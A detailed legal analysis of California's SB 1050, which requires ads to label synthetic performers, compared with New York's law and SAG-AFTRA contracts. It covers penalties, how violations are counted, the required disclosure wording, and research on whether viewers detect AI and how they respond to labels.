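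The word "constitutes" suggests that a missing label is a violation without any further element. The Legislature also declined to adopt a safe harbor TechNet requested for businesses that had made a "reasonable, documented good-faith determination" that they needed no label. In a civil case, a prosecutor could avoid the question of whether a further element is required by relying on the Unfair Competition Law's ban on unlawful practices, which generally does not require proof that the company knew it was breaking the law.

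The argument for applying false advertising law's "should be known" test to a missing disclosure is stronger in a criminal prosecution, because courts are reluctant to convict people who were neither dishonest nor careless. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach to artificial intelligence advertising*, which discusses an earlier draft, describes the missing disclosure as an omission that falls within "existing false advertising standards". On that reading, the test would apply.

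A court could therefore require proof of carelessness for a conviction but not for a civil penalty. Even if carelessness must be proved, a brand that never asked its agency how it made the performer would have a weak defense. New York's law is more lenient because it applies only to advertisers with actual knowledge.

### Broadcasters, platforms and other media

Television stations, streaming services and social networks do not have to check other people's advertisements for missing labels. The Senate Judiciary Committee warned in April that the February draft could make them liable for advertisements that they merely carried. Ashby agreed to an amendment under which an advertising medium has no duty until two things have happened:

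- A court has found that the advertisement breaks the law or has ordered its creator to stop publishing it.
- Someone has served the medium with the order and enough information to identify the advertisement.

A court order triggers the duty, but a viewer's complaint, a letter from SAG-AFTRA or a pending lawsuit does not. A judge can issue the order while the case is still in progress, because the statute includes injunctions under section 527 of the Code of Civil Procedure.

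The medium must then take the advertisement down in California and stop accepting payment for it "as soon as commercially reasonable and technically feasible", with no set number of days. A social network can probably disable a video within hours, but a broadcaster with a fixed schedule may need longer.

The order may not have to be about labeling. Section 17610(e) refers to a finding that the advertisement "violates this chapter", and the chapter in which GovBuddy's copy of the text places section 17610 also contains the general ban on false advertising. Suppose a commercial claims that a cream removes wrinkles, and a court finds that it does not. If the commercial contains a synthetic performer, a station that receives the order must stop showing it, even if it was properly labeled. If a real actress made the same claim, section 17610 would not require the station to do anything. The drafters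 may have meant only violations of SB 1050, but their wording is broader.

An entity that cannot take an advertisement down is not an advertising medium and has none of these duties. Ashby had promised to find an exemption for broadcasters that cannot control a broadcast's content. A local station that relays a network's program with the commercials already in it is a likely example, although a prosecutor could argue that the station can interrupt the signal.

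These protections do not help a medium that makes advertisements itself. If a local radio station writes a spot for a car dealer, generates the announcer's voice and airs the result, it has created the advertisement and caused its publication, so it must label the spot from the start, even without a court order. TechNet thanked legislators in August for limiting distributors' liability but warned that enforcement would "fall hardest on small advertisers and local broadcasters". For broadcasters, the warning makes most sense when they produce the commercials they air.

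### The required wording

The notice's wording must be "substantially similar" to one of the law's two model phrases, "this performance features a synthetic performer" or "no human performer is depicted". In June, TechNet objected to a "55-character text disclosure", the length of the first phrase when it included the word "digital". The final version of that phrase has 47 characters, and the second phrase has 30.

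"This ad features an AI-generated performer" is probably close enough, because it keeps the structure and meaning of the first phrase. "Made with AI" is riskier because it could refer to the music or the scenery, and section 17610(b) requires a notice that the advertisement includes a synthetic performer.

The shorter phrase, "no human performer is depicted", is false when real people also appear, as in a commercial where an AI-generated saleswoman talks to a human actor. An advertiser who used it there could face a claim under section 17500 for the label itself, since SB 1050 leaves the other advertising laws in force.

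The phrase also works badly for voices. Suppose an AI voice narrates a film of an empty car on a mountain road. The film does depict no human performer, but viewers can already see that, and the notice does not disclose that the narrator is artificial. Although the notice follows one of the law's models, it may not meet the separate duty to disclose a synthetic performer. The wording "This performance features a synthetic performer" avoids both problems.

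The final text requires only a disclosure "that the advertisement includes a synthetic performer", so a general notice is enough, even if it does not identify the performer. If three satisfied customers recommend a mattress and only one is AI-generated, viewers learn from such a notice that at least one is not real, but not which. The June version required a disclosure "that the performer is synthetic", which arguably meant that advertisers had to identify the performer.

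### Where and how long the notice must appear

The February draft required the notice to appear "in close proximity to the synthetic performer" and to last long enough for a reasonable consumer to understand it. The June amendments removed these rules after TechNet and its allies complained that a rigid format would not suit every kind of advertisement. The remaining general test requires the notice to be "difficult to miss, easily understandable" and presented so that a reasonable consumer would "notice, read, and comprehend" it, given the medium, format and context.

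An advertiser can therefore place the notice away from the performer, as long as people will still notice it. Section 17610 does not expressly require the notice to be inside the video, so a caption directly below it might be enough. A notice that people must open a link to see would almost certainly not be enough.

Manatt's *Real or Rendered?*, a law firm's article on New York's bill, recommends the Federal Trade Commission's principles on endorsements as a guide to what is conspicuous. The advice suits California too, because SB 1050 and the commission's endorsement guides both use the words "difficult to miss" and "easily understandable". Under those guides, a disclosure must take the same form as the claim, whether spoken, visual or both. SB 1050 does not adopt this rule, but a court could find it useful.

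A 15-second radio spot needs a spoken notice. The word "read" in the definition cannot apply literally to radio, but the instruction to take account of the medium lets the notice be heard instead. The longer model phrase would take up about a fifth of the spot. The advertiser can put it at the beginning or the end, and the AI announcer can read it. Speeding it up, as advertisers often do with legal terms, would make it easier to miss. If the spot runs on a music app, a written notice on the phone's screen is a poor substitute, because many listeners are not looking at their phones.

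**A vertical video** on a social network often plays without sound, so a notice that is only spoken could easily fail. The app's buttons and captions cover parts of the picture, and people often swipe away after a few seconds. The safest choice is readable text in a clear part of the picture whenever the synthetic performer is on screen. The law does not require the notice to last that long, but people who had already swiped away would not see a notice in the final two seconds.

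### Whether marks under the AI Transparency Act are enough

An advertiser cannot comply with SB 1050 by relying on the hidden record embedded under California's AI Transparency Act, because the disclosure must be clear and conspicuous and a viewer cannot see or hear that record. The act's main duties began on 2 August 2026, and SB 1000 rewrote many of them, with immediate effect, on 30 September, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 1050. The act still requires the hidden record, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

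SB 1000 also removed the duty to offer users a visible label. Senator Becker, who wrote the bill, argued that such labels imply that unlabeled content is authentic, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026). The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which also supported SB 1050, objected that visible labels are the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from. The Legislature removed this duty from its general AI law in the same session that it required visible labels for synthetic performers.

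An AI company may still add a visible mark voluntarily, but a small "AI-generated" logo would probably not satisfy SB 1050. It identifies the content as artificial but doesn't disclose that it includes a synthetic performer, and viewers may not notice it.

The act also requires large online platforms to detect records of origin and give users access to them from 1 January 2027, the day SB 1050 takes effect. SB 1000 did not amend the section on these duties, as the text reproduced by CalMatters (2026) shows. A platform's notice that a video contains AI-generated material would have the same weakness as the logo, and it would not appear when the commercial runs on television. The act's duties for makers of cameras and recorders start in 2028.

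The hidden record may be more useful as evidence. SB 1000 requires it to show whether the AI system created the content or only altered it, and AI companies must provide a free tool for checking. A brand could use the tool to test an agency's claim that it filmed a real actress. But screenshots and file compression can remove some marks, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, so finding no record would not prove that the actress is real.

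### Penalties and who can seek them

The maximum punishment for the misdemeanor is six months in a county jail, a fine of $2,500, or both. A criminal case over just a missing label seems unlikely, since a civil case is easier to prove and can lead to much larger penalties.

Only public prosecutors can seek the Unfair Competition Law's civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. County counsels can do so only in counties with more than 750,000 people, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. A judge setting the amount must consider factors such as how serious the misconduct was, how long it lasted, whether it was willful, and how wealthy the defendant is. New York instead has fixed penalties of $1,000 for a first offense and $5,000 for later ones, according to Manatt's *New York Synthetic Performer Law*.

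The maximum penalty in California may be twice as high. The False Advertising Law has its own civil penalty of up to $2,500, in section 17536, and prosecutors can seek penalties under both laws for the same conduct. This second penalty appears to be available for SB 1050 violations, because SB 1050 makes every violation a violation of section 17500 and preserves the existing remedies under that section. An advertiser could still argue that it is unavailable, since SB 1050 mentions only enforcement through the Unfair Competition Law.

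Private plaintiffs can seek only an injunction or restitution (their money back), and they must first show that the violation cost them money. A woman who paid $40 for a face cream would have to show that she would have paid less or not bought it if she had known the model was synthetic. A viewer who was merely annoyed could not sue. An actor who lost work to a synthetic performer would also struggle, because the loss would come from the advertiser's lawful decision to use AI, not from the missing label.

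### How courts count violations

SB 1050 does not define what counts as a single violation, and this matters more than the $2,500 figure. For example, if a company runs one unlabeled video on two platforms for 30 days and Californians view it 200,000 times, the bill does not specify whether to count violations by video, platform, day or view.

| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum under one law |
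|---|---|---|
| The advertisement | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each platform | 2 | $5,000 |
| Each day | 30 | $75,000 |
| Each view | 200,000 | $500 million |

*People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022) shows how large the totals can become. California sued Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Ethicon over marketing that played down the health risks of pelvic mesh implants. According to Justia's *California v. Johnson & Johnson*, the trial court found 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law. It imposed half the maximum penalty, $1,250, for each of these 275,195 violations, a total of nearly $344 million.

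The two counts overlapped. For example, when the appeals court struck out the penalties for sales representatives' visits to doctors, it removed 8,191 violations of one law and 6,066 of the other, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). The trial court's *Statement of Decision* suggests that the numbers differ because prosecutors can go back four years under the Unfair Competition Law but only three under the False Advertising Law.

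The appeals court found that the state had not proved that these visits and certain other spoken communications were likely to deceive doctors. It reduced the total by $42 million to $302 million (AP, 2022). Johnson & Johnson (2022) asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, objecting to penalties for materials "not proven to have reached consumers", but the Court declined.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had argued in the California appeal that courts should count the consumers a company advertised to, not its communications. That method helps a company that sends many brochures to the same people, but it would badly hurt the company in the table, which made one video that thousands of people watched.

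A court would be very unlikely to impose $500 million for a missing label. Johnson & Johnson's case involved willful statements about medical risks, and judges can set the amount for each violation far below the maximum. They can also count violations by something other than views, as a court did in a 2017 case against the online retailer Overstock, when it calculated penalties by the day. But SB 1050 does not rule out counting by view, so an advertiser cannot reliably estimate the cost of a mistake.

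### The enforcement changes that industry wanted

To limit this risk, TechNet and its allies proposed a $25,000 cap in their June letter, which complained of "uncapped per-impression penalties." The bill does not use the term "per-impression." The groups were predicting how courts would count violations, and their prediction was reasonable enough to worry a company that shows an advertisement millions of times. But the proposed cap equals the maximum penalty for only ten violations, so a large advertiser could treat it as a minor cost of a national campaign.

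They also wanted a cure period, which would give a company 30 days after written notice to correct an accidental error before anyone could sue. At the June hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee, Carl DeMaio raised a related concern about people who use AI without knowing every California rule. A cure period would help them, but it would also help a company that runs two-week campaigns, because each campaign would end before the 30 days did. Limiting the cure period to first-time or accidental errors would reduce that problem, but the August proposal applied to "any enforcement action".

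The third request was to end private suits. The Motion Picture Association wanted to leave enforcement to public prosecutors, while TechNet, in its August alert, asked that only the Attorney General enforce the law. It predicted "frivolous litigation over technical labeling disputes". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected few such suits because private plaintiffs can bring only a "limited action".

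The committee's prediction is plausible for individual shoppers, but the committee gave no figures and did not discuss class actions. A single $40 claim is not worth a lawsuit, but 100,000 of them combined could be, even if it remained difficult to prove that the missing label cost buyers money. A competitor that could prove lost sales might also seek an injunction. The Senate Appropriations Committee did not predict the number of cases and described the possible cost to the courts as "unknown, significant to major".

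The final law contains no cap, cure period or ban on private suits.

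## The same advertisement under New York's law and the actors' union contract

Besides California's law, an advertiser has to check New York's law on synthetic performers, which took effect on 9 June 2026. If it hires union actors, it also has to check its contract with SAG-AFTRA. Each of the three defines "synthetic performer" differently.

### New York's definition

Senator Michael Gianaris introduced the New York bill (New York State Senate, *Senate Bill S8420A*, 2025) in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 11 December 2025. It adds to section 396-b of the General Business Law, which until then mainly required dealers to identify themselves as dealers in their advertisements. The law firm MSK quotes the bill's justification that undisclosed synthetic performers "undermine one's ability to accurately distill fact from fiction".

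The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), the companion bill, contains the full text. It defines a synthetic performer as a "digitally created asset" that meets three requirements:

- A computer created, reproduced or modified it "using generative artificial intelligence or a software algorithm".
- It "is intended to create the impression" that it is giving an audiovisual or visual performance of a human performer.
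- The performer is "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer".

The duty to disclose falls on a business that "produces or creates" an advertisement for property or services, in any medium. It is unclear whether this includes advertising agencies. ABC News reported that their trade association complained the law would burden both brands and agencies. Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026), a law firm's client alert, calls the question unsettled but places the main responsibility on the brand. The advertisement must be for "any such" property or service, which the firm reads as one that the business itself deals in. This reading fits the words well, since a shampoo advertisement is for a product that the shampoo company deals in and its agency does not.

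### What the advertiser has to know

New York's disclosure duty applies only if the business has "actual knowledge" that the advertisement contains a synthetic performer. If an agency assures the shampoo company that it filmed a real model, and the company believes the agency, the company has no duty to disclose, even if one more question would have revealed the truth. SB 1050 does not require actual knowledge.

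It is unclear whose knowledge counts as the company's. A junior editor might know that the model in an advertisement is artificial when nobody who approved the advertisement does. According to Croke Fairchild, the original bill also counted what an "agent or employee" knew, but legislators dropped those words.

Under this requirement, keeping careful records of how an agency made each figure in an ad can give the company the knowledge that triggers the duty to disclose. Croke Fairchild recommends keeping the records anyway, because deliberate ignorance looks bad in court and the company may need them to prove an exemption.

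### Exemptions and penalties

New York exempts audio advertisements, those that use AI only to translate a human performer's speech, and those for expressive works. The exemption for expressive works carries the same condition as California's. New York has no exemption for accessibility features, so a lifelike AI sign language interpreter in a video may need a label there but not in California.

Newspapers, television stations, streaming services and other media that only carry an advertisement have no duties under the New York law, but in California they must take an advertisement down after receiving a court order. New York's original bill protected media only if they corrected violations within five days of written notice. Croke Fairchild warns that several published summaries still describe that version.

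The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, but the law does not define a violation. A company that runs one unlabeled video in 20 places would owe $1,000 if the video counts as one violation, or $96,000 if each placement counts separately. *Fake performer, real penalty*, a guide from the law firm Reed Smith, predicts that the amounts will grow quickly for companies that run many campaigns.

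### Enforcement since June

The New York law does not name an enforcer, though lawyers expect the state Attorney General to enforce it using the office's general powers. Consumers cannot sue under the law, but someone who was deceived might sue under section 349 of the General Business Law, New York's general ban on deceptive business practices.

The Attorney General's office has begun to receive complaints from the public, according to Net Influencer's *New York AI Disclosure Law Draws First Complaints*, which cites Bloomberg Law. No penalty appears to be public. At the end of August, Croke Fairchild knew of no major lawsuit challenging the law and no guidance from the Attorney General. Advertisers therefore have no official answer to basic questions, such as how large a label must be.

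The federal government could also intervene. Just after Hochul signed the law, President Trump signed an executive order pressing states not to regulate AI, ABC News reported. The order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but lawyers disagree about whether it was meant to cover a disclosure rule like New York's.

### The two laws compared

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
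| Technology | Generative AI or "a software algorithm" | Generative AI only |
| Realism | Intended to give the impression of a human performance | Gives a "realistic impression" of one, whatever the intention |
| Identity | Not recognizable as a "natural performer" | Not recognizable as a "natural person" |
| Audio-only advertisements | Exempt | Covered |
| Still images | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
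| Prominence | No test | Must meet one of three tests |
| Knowledge | Actual knowledge required | No express requirement |
| Civil penalties | $1,000, then $5,000 | Up to $2,500 per violation, possibly under each of two laws |

**Realism.** New York's test depends on whether someone intended the figure to seem human, while California's depends on whether it does. Suppose a travel company tries to generate a convincing tour guide but gets a waxy figure that nobody would take for a person. New York's definition could cover the guide because the company meant her to seem human, but California's probably would not. If the company wanted an obvious cartoon and the software produced a lifelike woman, the outcomes would be reversed. Such cases should be rare, because an advertiser normally sees the figure before publishing it and can be taken to intend the impression it gives.

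Read literally, New York's law requires a label for a recognizable AI copy of a dentist but not for one of a film star, because only the film star is a "performer." A court might avoid this result by treating anyone who appears in an advertisement as a performer. California removed this problem from its bill in August.

A September bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would delete the words about recognition from this part of the law. It was introduced at the request of Assemblymember Rosenthal, who also introduced the original Assembly bill. It would exempt a digital replica only if the rights holder or the law authorizes its use. An unauthorized replica of a star would then need a label, though the label would not make up for the missing consent.

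Deleting those words could mean that retouched footage of a known actor needs a label. The definition would still include assets that a computer "modified" with a software algorithm, and the clearest reason such footage needs no label now is that the actor is recognizable. An advertiser would have to argue instead that the footage is not a "digitally created asset" or that it counts as an authorized replica.

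**Still images.** New York's law applies in "any medium", and a purely visual performance is enough. Its exemption for media also lists magazines and billboards, which suggests that legislators expected the law to cover advertisements in them. Croke Fairchild says AI-generated models in product photographs are common candidates for a label. A clothing company's AI-generated photograph of a woman in a coat may therefore need a label in New York but probably not in California.

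### The definition in the commercials contract

In its letter of 8 June, TechNet asked California to adopt a third definition, the one in the union's contract for commercials. The group called it a "negotiated industry standard" that covered AI-generated figures but not ordinary production tools.

The contract that SAG-AFTRA (2025) negotiated with the Joint Policy Committee, which bargains for advertisers and agencies, runs until 31 March 2028. Union members approved it, together with a separate contract for audio commercials, by 96.9% to 3.1%, according to SAG-AFTRA. It defines a synthetic performer as a digitally created asset that meets three conditions:

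- It "is intended to and does create" the clear impression of a human performer, one the producer knows or should know is not recognizable as an identifiable human performer.
- No human performer voices it.
- It is not a digital replica.

The definition applies to assets made with generative AI, which the contract distinguishes from "traditional AI" technologies such as computer-generated imagery and visual effects.

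Like the contract's definition, California's final text covers only generative AI. They differ most over figures with human voices. Under the contract's definition, a skincare company could have avoided labeling its generated saleswoman by hiring an actor to speak her lines. SB 1050 requires the label anyway, because the woman on screen is still artificial.

The exclusion makes sense in a labor contract because a union member who supplies the voice still has a job and a fee. It makes less sense in a consumer law, since a viewer who believes the woman is real is just as mistaken when a human speaks for her. The union therefore sponsored a law with a broader definition than the one it had negotiated for its members.

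### Paying for a synthetic performer

The contract's definition determines when an advertiser owes money or has to bargain. A producer may not use a synthetic performer "primarily or materially" to save money on performers. If it does, it must pay the union's health and retirement plans what a human would have earned in the role.

If a producer makes a permitted use of a synthetic performer in a commercial that also has a human principal performer on camera, it must pay one and a half session fees (the basic charge for a performer's work on a commercial) for the synthetic performer, plus benefit contributions. It must also pay the fees a human in the same role would have earned when the commercial ran. If every performer is synthetic, the producer and the union must negotiate in good faith over what contribution, if any, is due.

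The contract also applies when a producer makes the figure by putting a performer's name, photograph or recording into a prompt. The producer needs that performer's consent and must bargain over payment, which must be at least the minimum session fee. Neither state's labeling law has an equivalent rule.

### The 2026 film and television agreement

The union's agreement with the film and television studios uses the shorter term "Synthetic". The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes a definition close to the one for commercials, with the added condition that the producer has hired no natural performer for the role. The agreement runs from July 2026 to June 2030, and 91.4% of voting members approved it, according to Screen Daily.

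The studios accepted "a principle strongly favoring human performances" and agreed that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators that the agreement "bars" other uses, which is stronger than the wording in the agents' summary. But a producer must give notice and bargain, and if it breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration for damages, which may exceed what a human would have earned.

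The agreement does not define "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. But a producer must show that the synthetic performer adds value compared with both a human actor and a digital replica of a union member. If a studio says a stunt is too dangerous for a person, the union can ask why it did not use a replica, whose owner would have to consent and be paid.

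Observers had expected the union to seek a payment nicknamed the "Tilly Tax", after Tilly Norwood. A production that used a synthetic performer would have paid a fund the amount a union member would have earned in the role. Studio sources told TheWrap that the studios would not accept this because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month and thinks the delay and uncertainty will discourage studios from using synthetic performers.

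These rules cover productions, not the advertisements for them. If a studio bargains with the union and puts a synthetic performer in a film, it can show the same character in the trailer without a label in either state, so the audience may not know that the character is artificial.

### Why a contract is a poor model for a labeling law

A union contract binds only the companies that sign it or agree to its terms. A small supplement seller that has never hired a union actor has no obligations under the commercials contract, even if its advertisements show invented customers. Both state laws can still apply to that seller.

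The parties to a contract can also tolerate a vaguer definition, because they deal with each other repeatedly, the union can demand production records in a dispute, and they can rewrite the terms when the contract expires. A viewer has none of these advantages, and an advertiser facing a public prosecutor cannot negotiate what a word means.

The state laws and the union contract apply separately. An advertiser that pays the union's benefit plans in full must still label the advertisement where state law requires it, and labeling it does not reduce the payment.

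### Three advertisements

If a mattress company uses a human-sounding AI voice to read a 30-second podcast advertisement, California requires a spoken label because the voice provides the narration. New York exempts audio advertisements, so it does not require a label.

If the company puts the same voice over a video of the mattress, it is unclear whether New York requires a disclosure. The advertisement is no longer audio-only, but a synthetic performer must still seem to give an audiovisual or visual performance, and a voice alone arguably does not. The sponsor's memorandum described a definition that included "audio" performances, but the enacted text omits the word, which favors the company. Croke Fairchild still advises against assuming that such a voice is exempt. California clearly requires a label for the video.

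**A video with AI figures in the background.** A human actor in a café praises the coffee she is drinking while blurred AI-generated customers chat behind her. Because the customers are not prominent, California requires no label as long as they do not illustrate or react to the pitch.

New York has no prominence test, so the coffee company probably needs a label if it knows about the customers. The company could argue that a blurred shape does not give the "performance of a human performer". But advertisers pay human extras to appear as blurred figures in the background, and the statute does not distinguish extras from stars. Croke Fairchild considers the question unresolved and a label the cautious choice. If an editor added the customers without telling the company, the company may lack the knowledge that New York requires.

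**A computer-animated human made without generative AI.** A bank's animators model a lifelike spokesman by hand with conventional software, and a little-known actor provides the voice. The spokesman looks into the camera and explains the bank's savings account. California requires no label, because the bank did not use generative AI to create any part of him.

New York's law probably treats the bank's animated spokesman as a synthetic performer. Animation software runs on algorithms, and the law lists "or a software algorithm" as an alternative to generative AI, so the phrase would add little if it covered only generative AI. No court has decided whether it includes conventional computer animation, and the bank could argue that legislators were concerned with AI. The commercials contract would not treat the spokesman as a synthetic performer, because he is conventional animation and because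 a human voices him.

### Running one version nationwide

A company that wants to run one version of each advertisement in both states has to follow whichever state's law is stricter on each point. It would add a spoken label to the podcast spot, which only California requires, and on-screen labels to the café and bank videos, which only New York requires.

The mattress company could instead make separate versions where the medium allows. Podcast networks and streaming services can often send different advertisements to different states, so the company might run the labeled spot only in California. A commercial on a national television network is harder to vary by state.

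Law firms disagree about whether New York's law applies to every national campaign. Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* advises that it covers any company whose advertisements reach consumers in New York. Croke Fairchild notes that the disclosure duty does not contain the phrase "in this state", which appears elsewhere in the same section, and considers the law's reach an open question. It still recommends treating national advertisements as covered, and Reed Smith suggests adding a label if the advertisement could reach New York.

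One label can usually satisfy both states. New York prescribes no wording, so California's "this performance features a synthetic performer" should be enough if it is conspicuous. In the café video, however, that phrase might make viewers think the actor is artificial. Since only New York is likely to require a label on this video, the company could write "the people in the background are synthetic performers" instead. Calling the bank's spokesman an "AI-generated performer" would be false, because the animators did not use generative AI.

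The September bill would also require the label in audiovisual advertisements to stay visible for as long as the synthetic performer appears. California requires only that consumers notice and understand the disclosure, so a national advertiser would have to follow New York's stricter rule if the bill passed.

If a synthetic performer plays an invented customer who says the mattress cured her back pain, the company risks breaking a Federal Trade Commission rule against fake testimonials, which applies in every state. Croke Fairchild warns that disclosing the performer would not prevent the violation, because the endorsement would still be false.

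## The dispute over requiring a label without proof of deception

SB 1050 requires a label even on an advertisement that misleads nobody about the product. If a synthetic performer opens an umbrella in a commercial and the umbrella works as shown, the company must still disclose that the performer is synthetic. A prosecutor would probably have no case under ordinary false advertising law, because the commercial shows the product accurately.

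A viewer of that commercial could mistakenly think that a real woman is holding the umbrella, or that the umbrella is better than it is. Section 17610 comes close to requiring that viewers be mistaken about the woman, since a synthetic performer must give a realistic impression of a human performance. It does not require that they be mistaken about the umbrella, or that the missing information be material, meaning likely to affect a reasonable consumer's decision.

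TechNet told Assembly members in August that the bill would label advertisements that "deceive no one". This advertisement therefore fits that description as far as the umbrella is concerned, but it does deceive viewers about the woman. The dispute is over whether a false belief about the performer justifies a label when that belief doesn't change what anyone buys.

### A rule limited to material deception

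In their June letter, TechNet and its allies proposed requiring a label only if the synthetic performer was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about a material claim or feature of the product. They argued that California had consistently tied disclosure requirements to a risk of material deception.

That overstates the pattern, since building contractors in California must include their license numbers in advertisements whether or not anyone would be misled without them. But TechNet could have cited a closer precedent, the state's 2018 law on bots (automated online accounts). In sales, that law applies only to someone who uses a bot intending to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication. Legislators chose not to include a similar deception requirement in SB 1050.

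With TechNet's amendment, SB 1050 would have added little to existing law. An advertisement that is likely to deceive reasonable consumers about a material claim can already violate section 17500, with or without a label. The amendment might have helped prosecutors a little by confirming that a synthetic performer can be the source of the deception. But it would not have covered advertisements in which a generated saleswoman makes only true statements, which are the main case where SB 1050 adds to existing law.

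### The testimonial alternative

SAG-AFTRA and the studios came closest to a compromise over the union's example of the synthetic teenager in an acne cream advertisement. According to CalMatters, Melissa Patack of the Motion Picture Association told the Assembly's privacy committee that the studios would probably not oppose a bill limited to synthetic performers "testifying to something that happened to them".

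In May, Reason Foundation had suggested a similar rule for advertisements that look like genuine testimonials or professional endorsements. It pointed out that California does not require every advertisement to disclose that "these people are actors". Advertisers use labels such as "actor portrayal" when viewers might otherwise think they are watching a real customer.

This is a serious objection to the breadth of SB 1050. Viewers know that an actor who smiles on a mattress may never have slept on it, so they need no warning. A generated actor has never slept on it either, and viewers can't learn from either one whether the mattress is comfortable.

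The comparison works less well for products that people judge by looking at a body. A real coat has to hang on a human model, however flattering the light, but a generated coat can fall in ways the real fabric never would. The Senate Judiciary Committee similarly wrote that synthetic performers can have a "visual flawlessness" that is impossible in real life. This is a good reason to label advertisements for cosmetics, clothes and gyms, but it gives little reason to label a voice that reads out a furniture store's opening hours.

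Audiences have also known for decades that commercials use actors, but many do not yet assume that the actor may not exist. This reply may weaken if synthetic performers become as familiar as actors, because viewers will presumably start to expect them and learn less from the label.

A rule about performers who "testify" could miss the example that inspired it. Shane Gusman of SAG-AFTRA described before-and-after images of a teenager, who might never speak in the advertisement. Reason Foundation's version would probably cover those images because it includes believable depictions of an outcome. A testimonial rule would also apply largely to advertisements that are already unlawful, because an invented customer has no experience to report, even if the advertisement is labeled. The rule would be most useful for reenactments, in which a generated performer retells a real customer's true story.

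### The claim that viewers are entitled to know

Assemblymember Carl DeMaio asked supporters what harm an invented character does. Gusman answered that a consumer may assume the figure is a real person who has "benefited from a product", which "inherently misleads" them. That answer applies to the acne cream example, but it is an argument for the testimonial rule and does not explain why the woman with the umbrella needs a label.

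Tim Friedlander of the National Association of Voice Actors went further a week later. He told the Assembly's arts committee that an unlabeled synthetic performer is "by its very nature untrue and deceptive", according to CalMatters, and that a human performer brings experience and accountability. The accountability argument seems weak, because an actor who reads a script does not normally vouch for it, although she can refuse the job.

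The privacy committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, gave a reason that applies to any product. She granted that the human in a commercial is often an actor, but she wanted to know whether she was watching a human. She said her 11-year-old son now calls out which advertisements are AI as he watches them. Tina McKinnor, who supported the bill in the arts committee, conceded that "the message may not be deceptive" but still wanted disclosure.

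This is a better defense of the text than the deception argument, because it explains why the umbrella commercial needs a label. But the benefit goes only to people who care whether a performer is human, and the supporters who testified in June gave no figure for how many do. The argument also fits poorly with the law's exemptions, since a licensed AI copy of a film star needs no label even though it is no more real than an invented woman. Courts are also warier when a state's aim is to satisfy curiosity than when its aim is to prevent deception.

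DeMaio suspected that the bill's real aim was to keep union actors in work, and said that supporters should be open about that. Gusman did not deny that this was one aim ("we are protecting our artists"), but said the union would not have brought the bill if it did not benefit consumers.

### How often people mistake AI for a human

The Senate Judiciary Committee described synthetic content as "virtually impossible to distinguish" from authentic material. It cited no test of whether viewers can tell the two apart, and research supports a somewhat weaker claim.

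*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Participants distinguished real from fake correctly 55.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored about 53% on images, 57% on video and 62% on audio, but the margins of error were so wide that none of these results was clearly better than chance. Many of the experiments used older tools or altered footage of real people, so they are an imperfect guide to whether people would recognize an invented saleswoman made in 2026 as synthetic.

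Two studies from 2025 come closer to the law's subject, because they tested faces and voices that belong to nobody:

- **Faces.** Gray and colleagues, in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested 664 people. Participants with ordinary ability identified only 31% of the generated faces as fake, which is worse than guessing. Those who first had about five minutes of training identified 51%.
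- **Voices.** Lavan and colleagues, in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played listeners 40 human and 40 AI voices. Listeners took 41% of the wholly invented voices for human, against 58% of the voices cloned from real people. They recognized only 62% of the human voices as human.

The voice clones fooled more listeners than the invented voices did, but SB 1050 requires a label on an invented voice and usually not on a recognizable clone. Voice generators have improved since the researchers made their recordings, so invented voices may now fool as many listeners as clones do.

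All these participants knew that some of what they saw or heard was fake, and they were trying to spot it. Someone half-watching television is not looking for fakes and so probably notices less. But a commercial offers clues that a single photograph lacks, such as movement and speech. On balance, the research supports the Legislature's finding that people could reasonably mistake a synthetic performance for a human one, though it does not show that the mistake leads them to buy anything.

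### What labels do to trust and clicks

Evidence on labels bears more directly on materiality but is less consistent. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people or companies disclosed using AI. Disclosure reduced trust across a range of settings. In the experiment closest to SB 1050, trust in a company fell by about 18% when it disclosed using AI in its advertising.

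In *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness*, Lee and colleagues (2025) combined laboratory experiments with a field test. Advertisements that AI created from scratch drew about 19% more clicks than those by human designers, but disclosing the AI's role made advertisements almost a third less effective.

Yahoo and the advertising group Publicis Media reported the opposite in 2024. When people noticed an AI disclosure, they rated the advertisement 73% more trustworthy, and their trust in the company rose by 96%. Both firms make money from advertising, though, and people who notice small print may differ from those who miss it.

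If labels do put buyers off, both sides in a lawsuit could use the finding. California could argue that the information must matter to people because they act on it. An advertiser could reply that the label reduces its sales without revealing anything about the product, and that people are reacting to the word "synthetic" more than to any fact they need. The data fit both arguments. The experiments also tested general statements about AI, not SB 1050's wording, and saying that AI made an advertisement is different from saying that the person in it does not exist.

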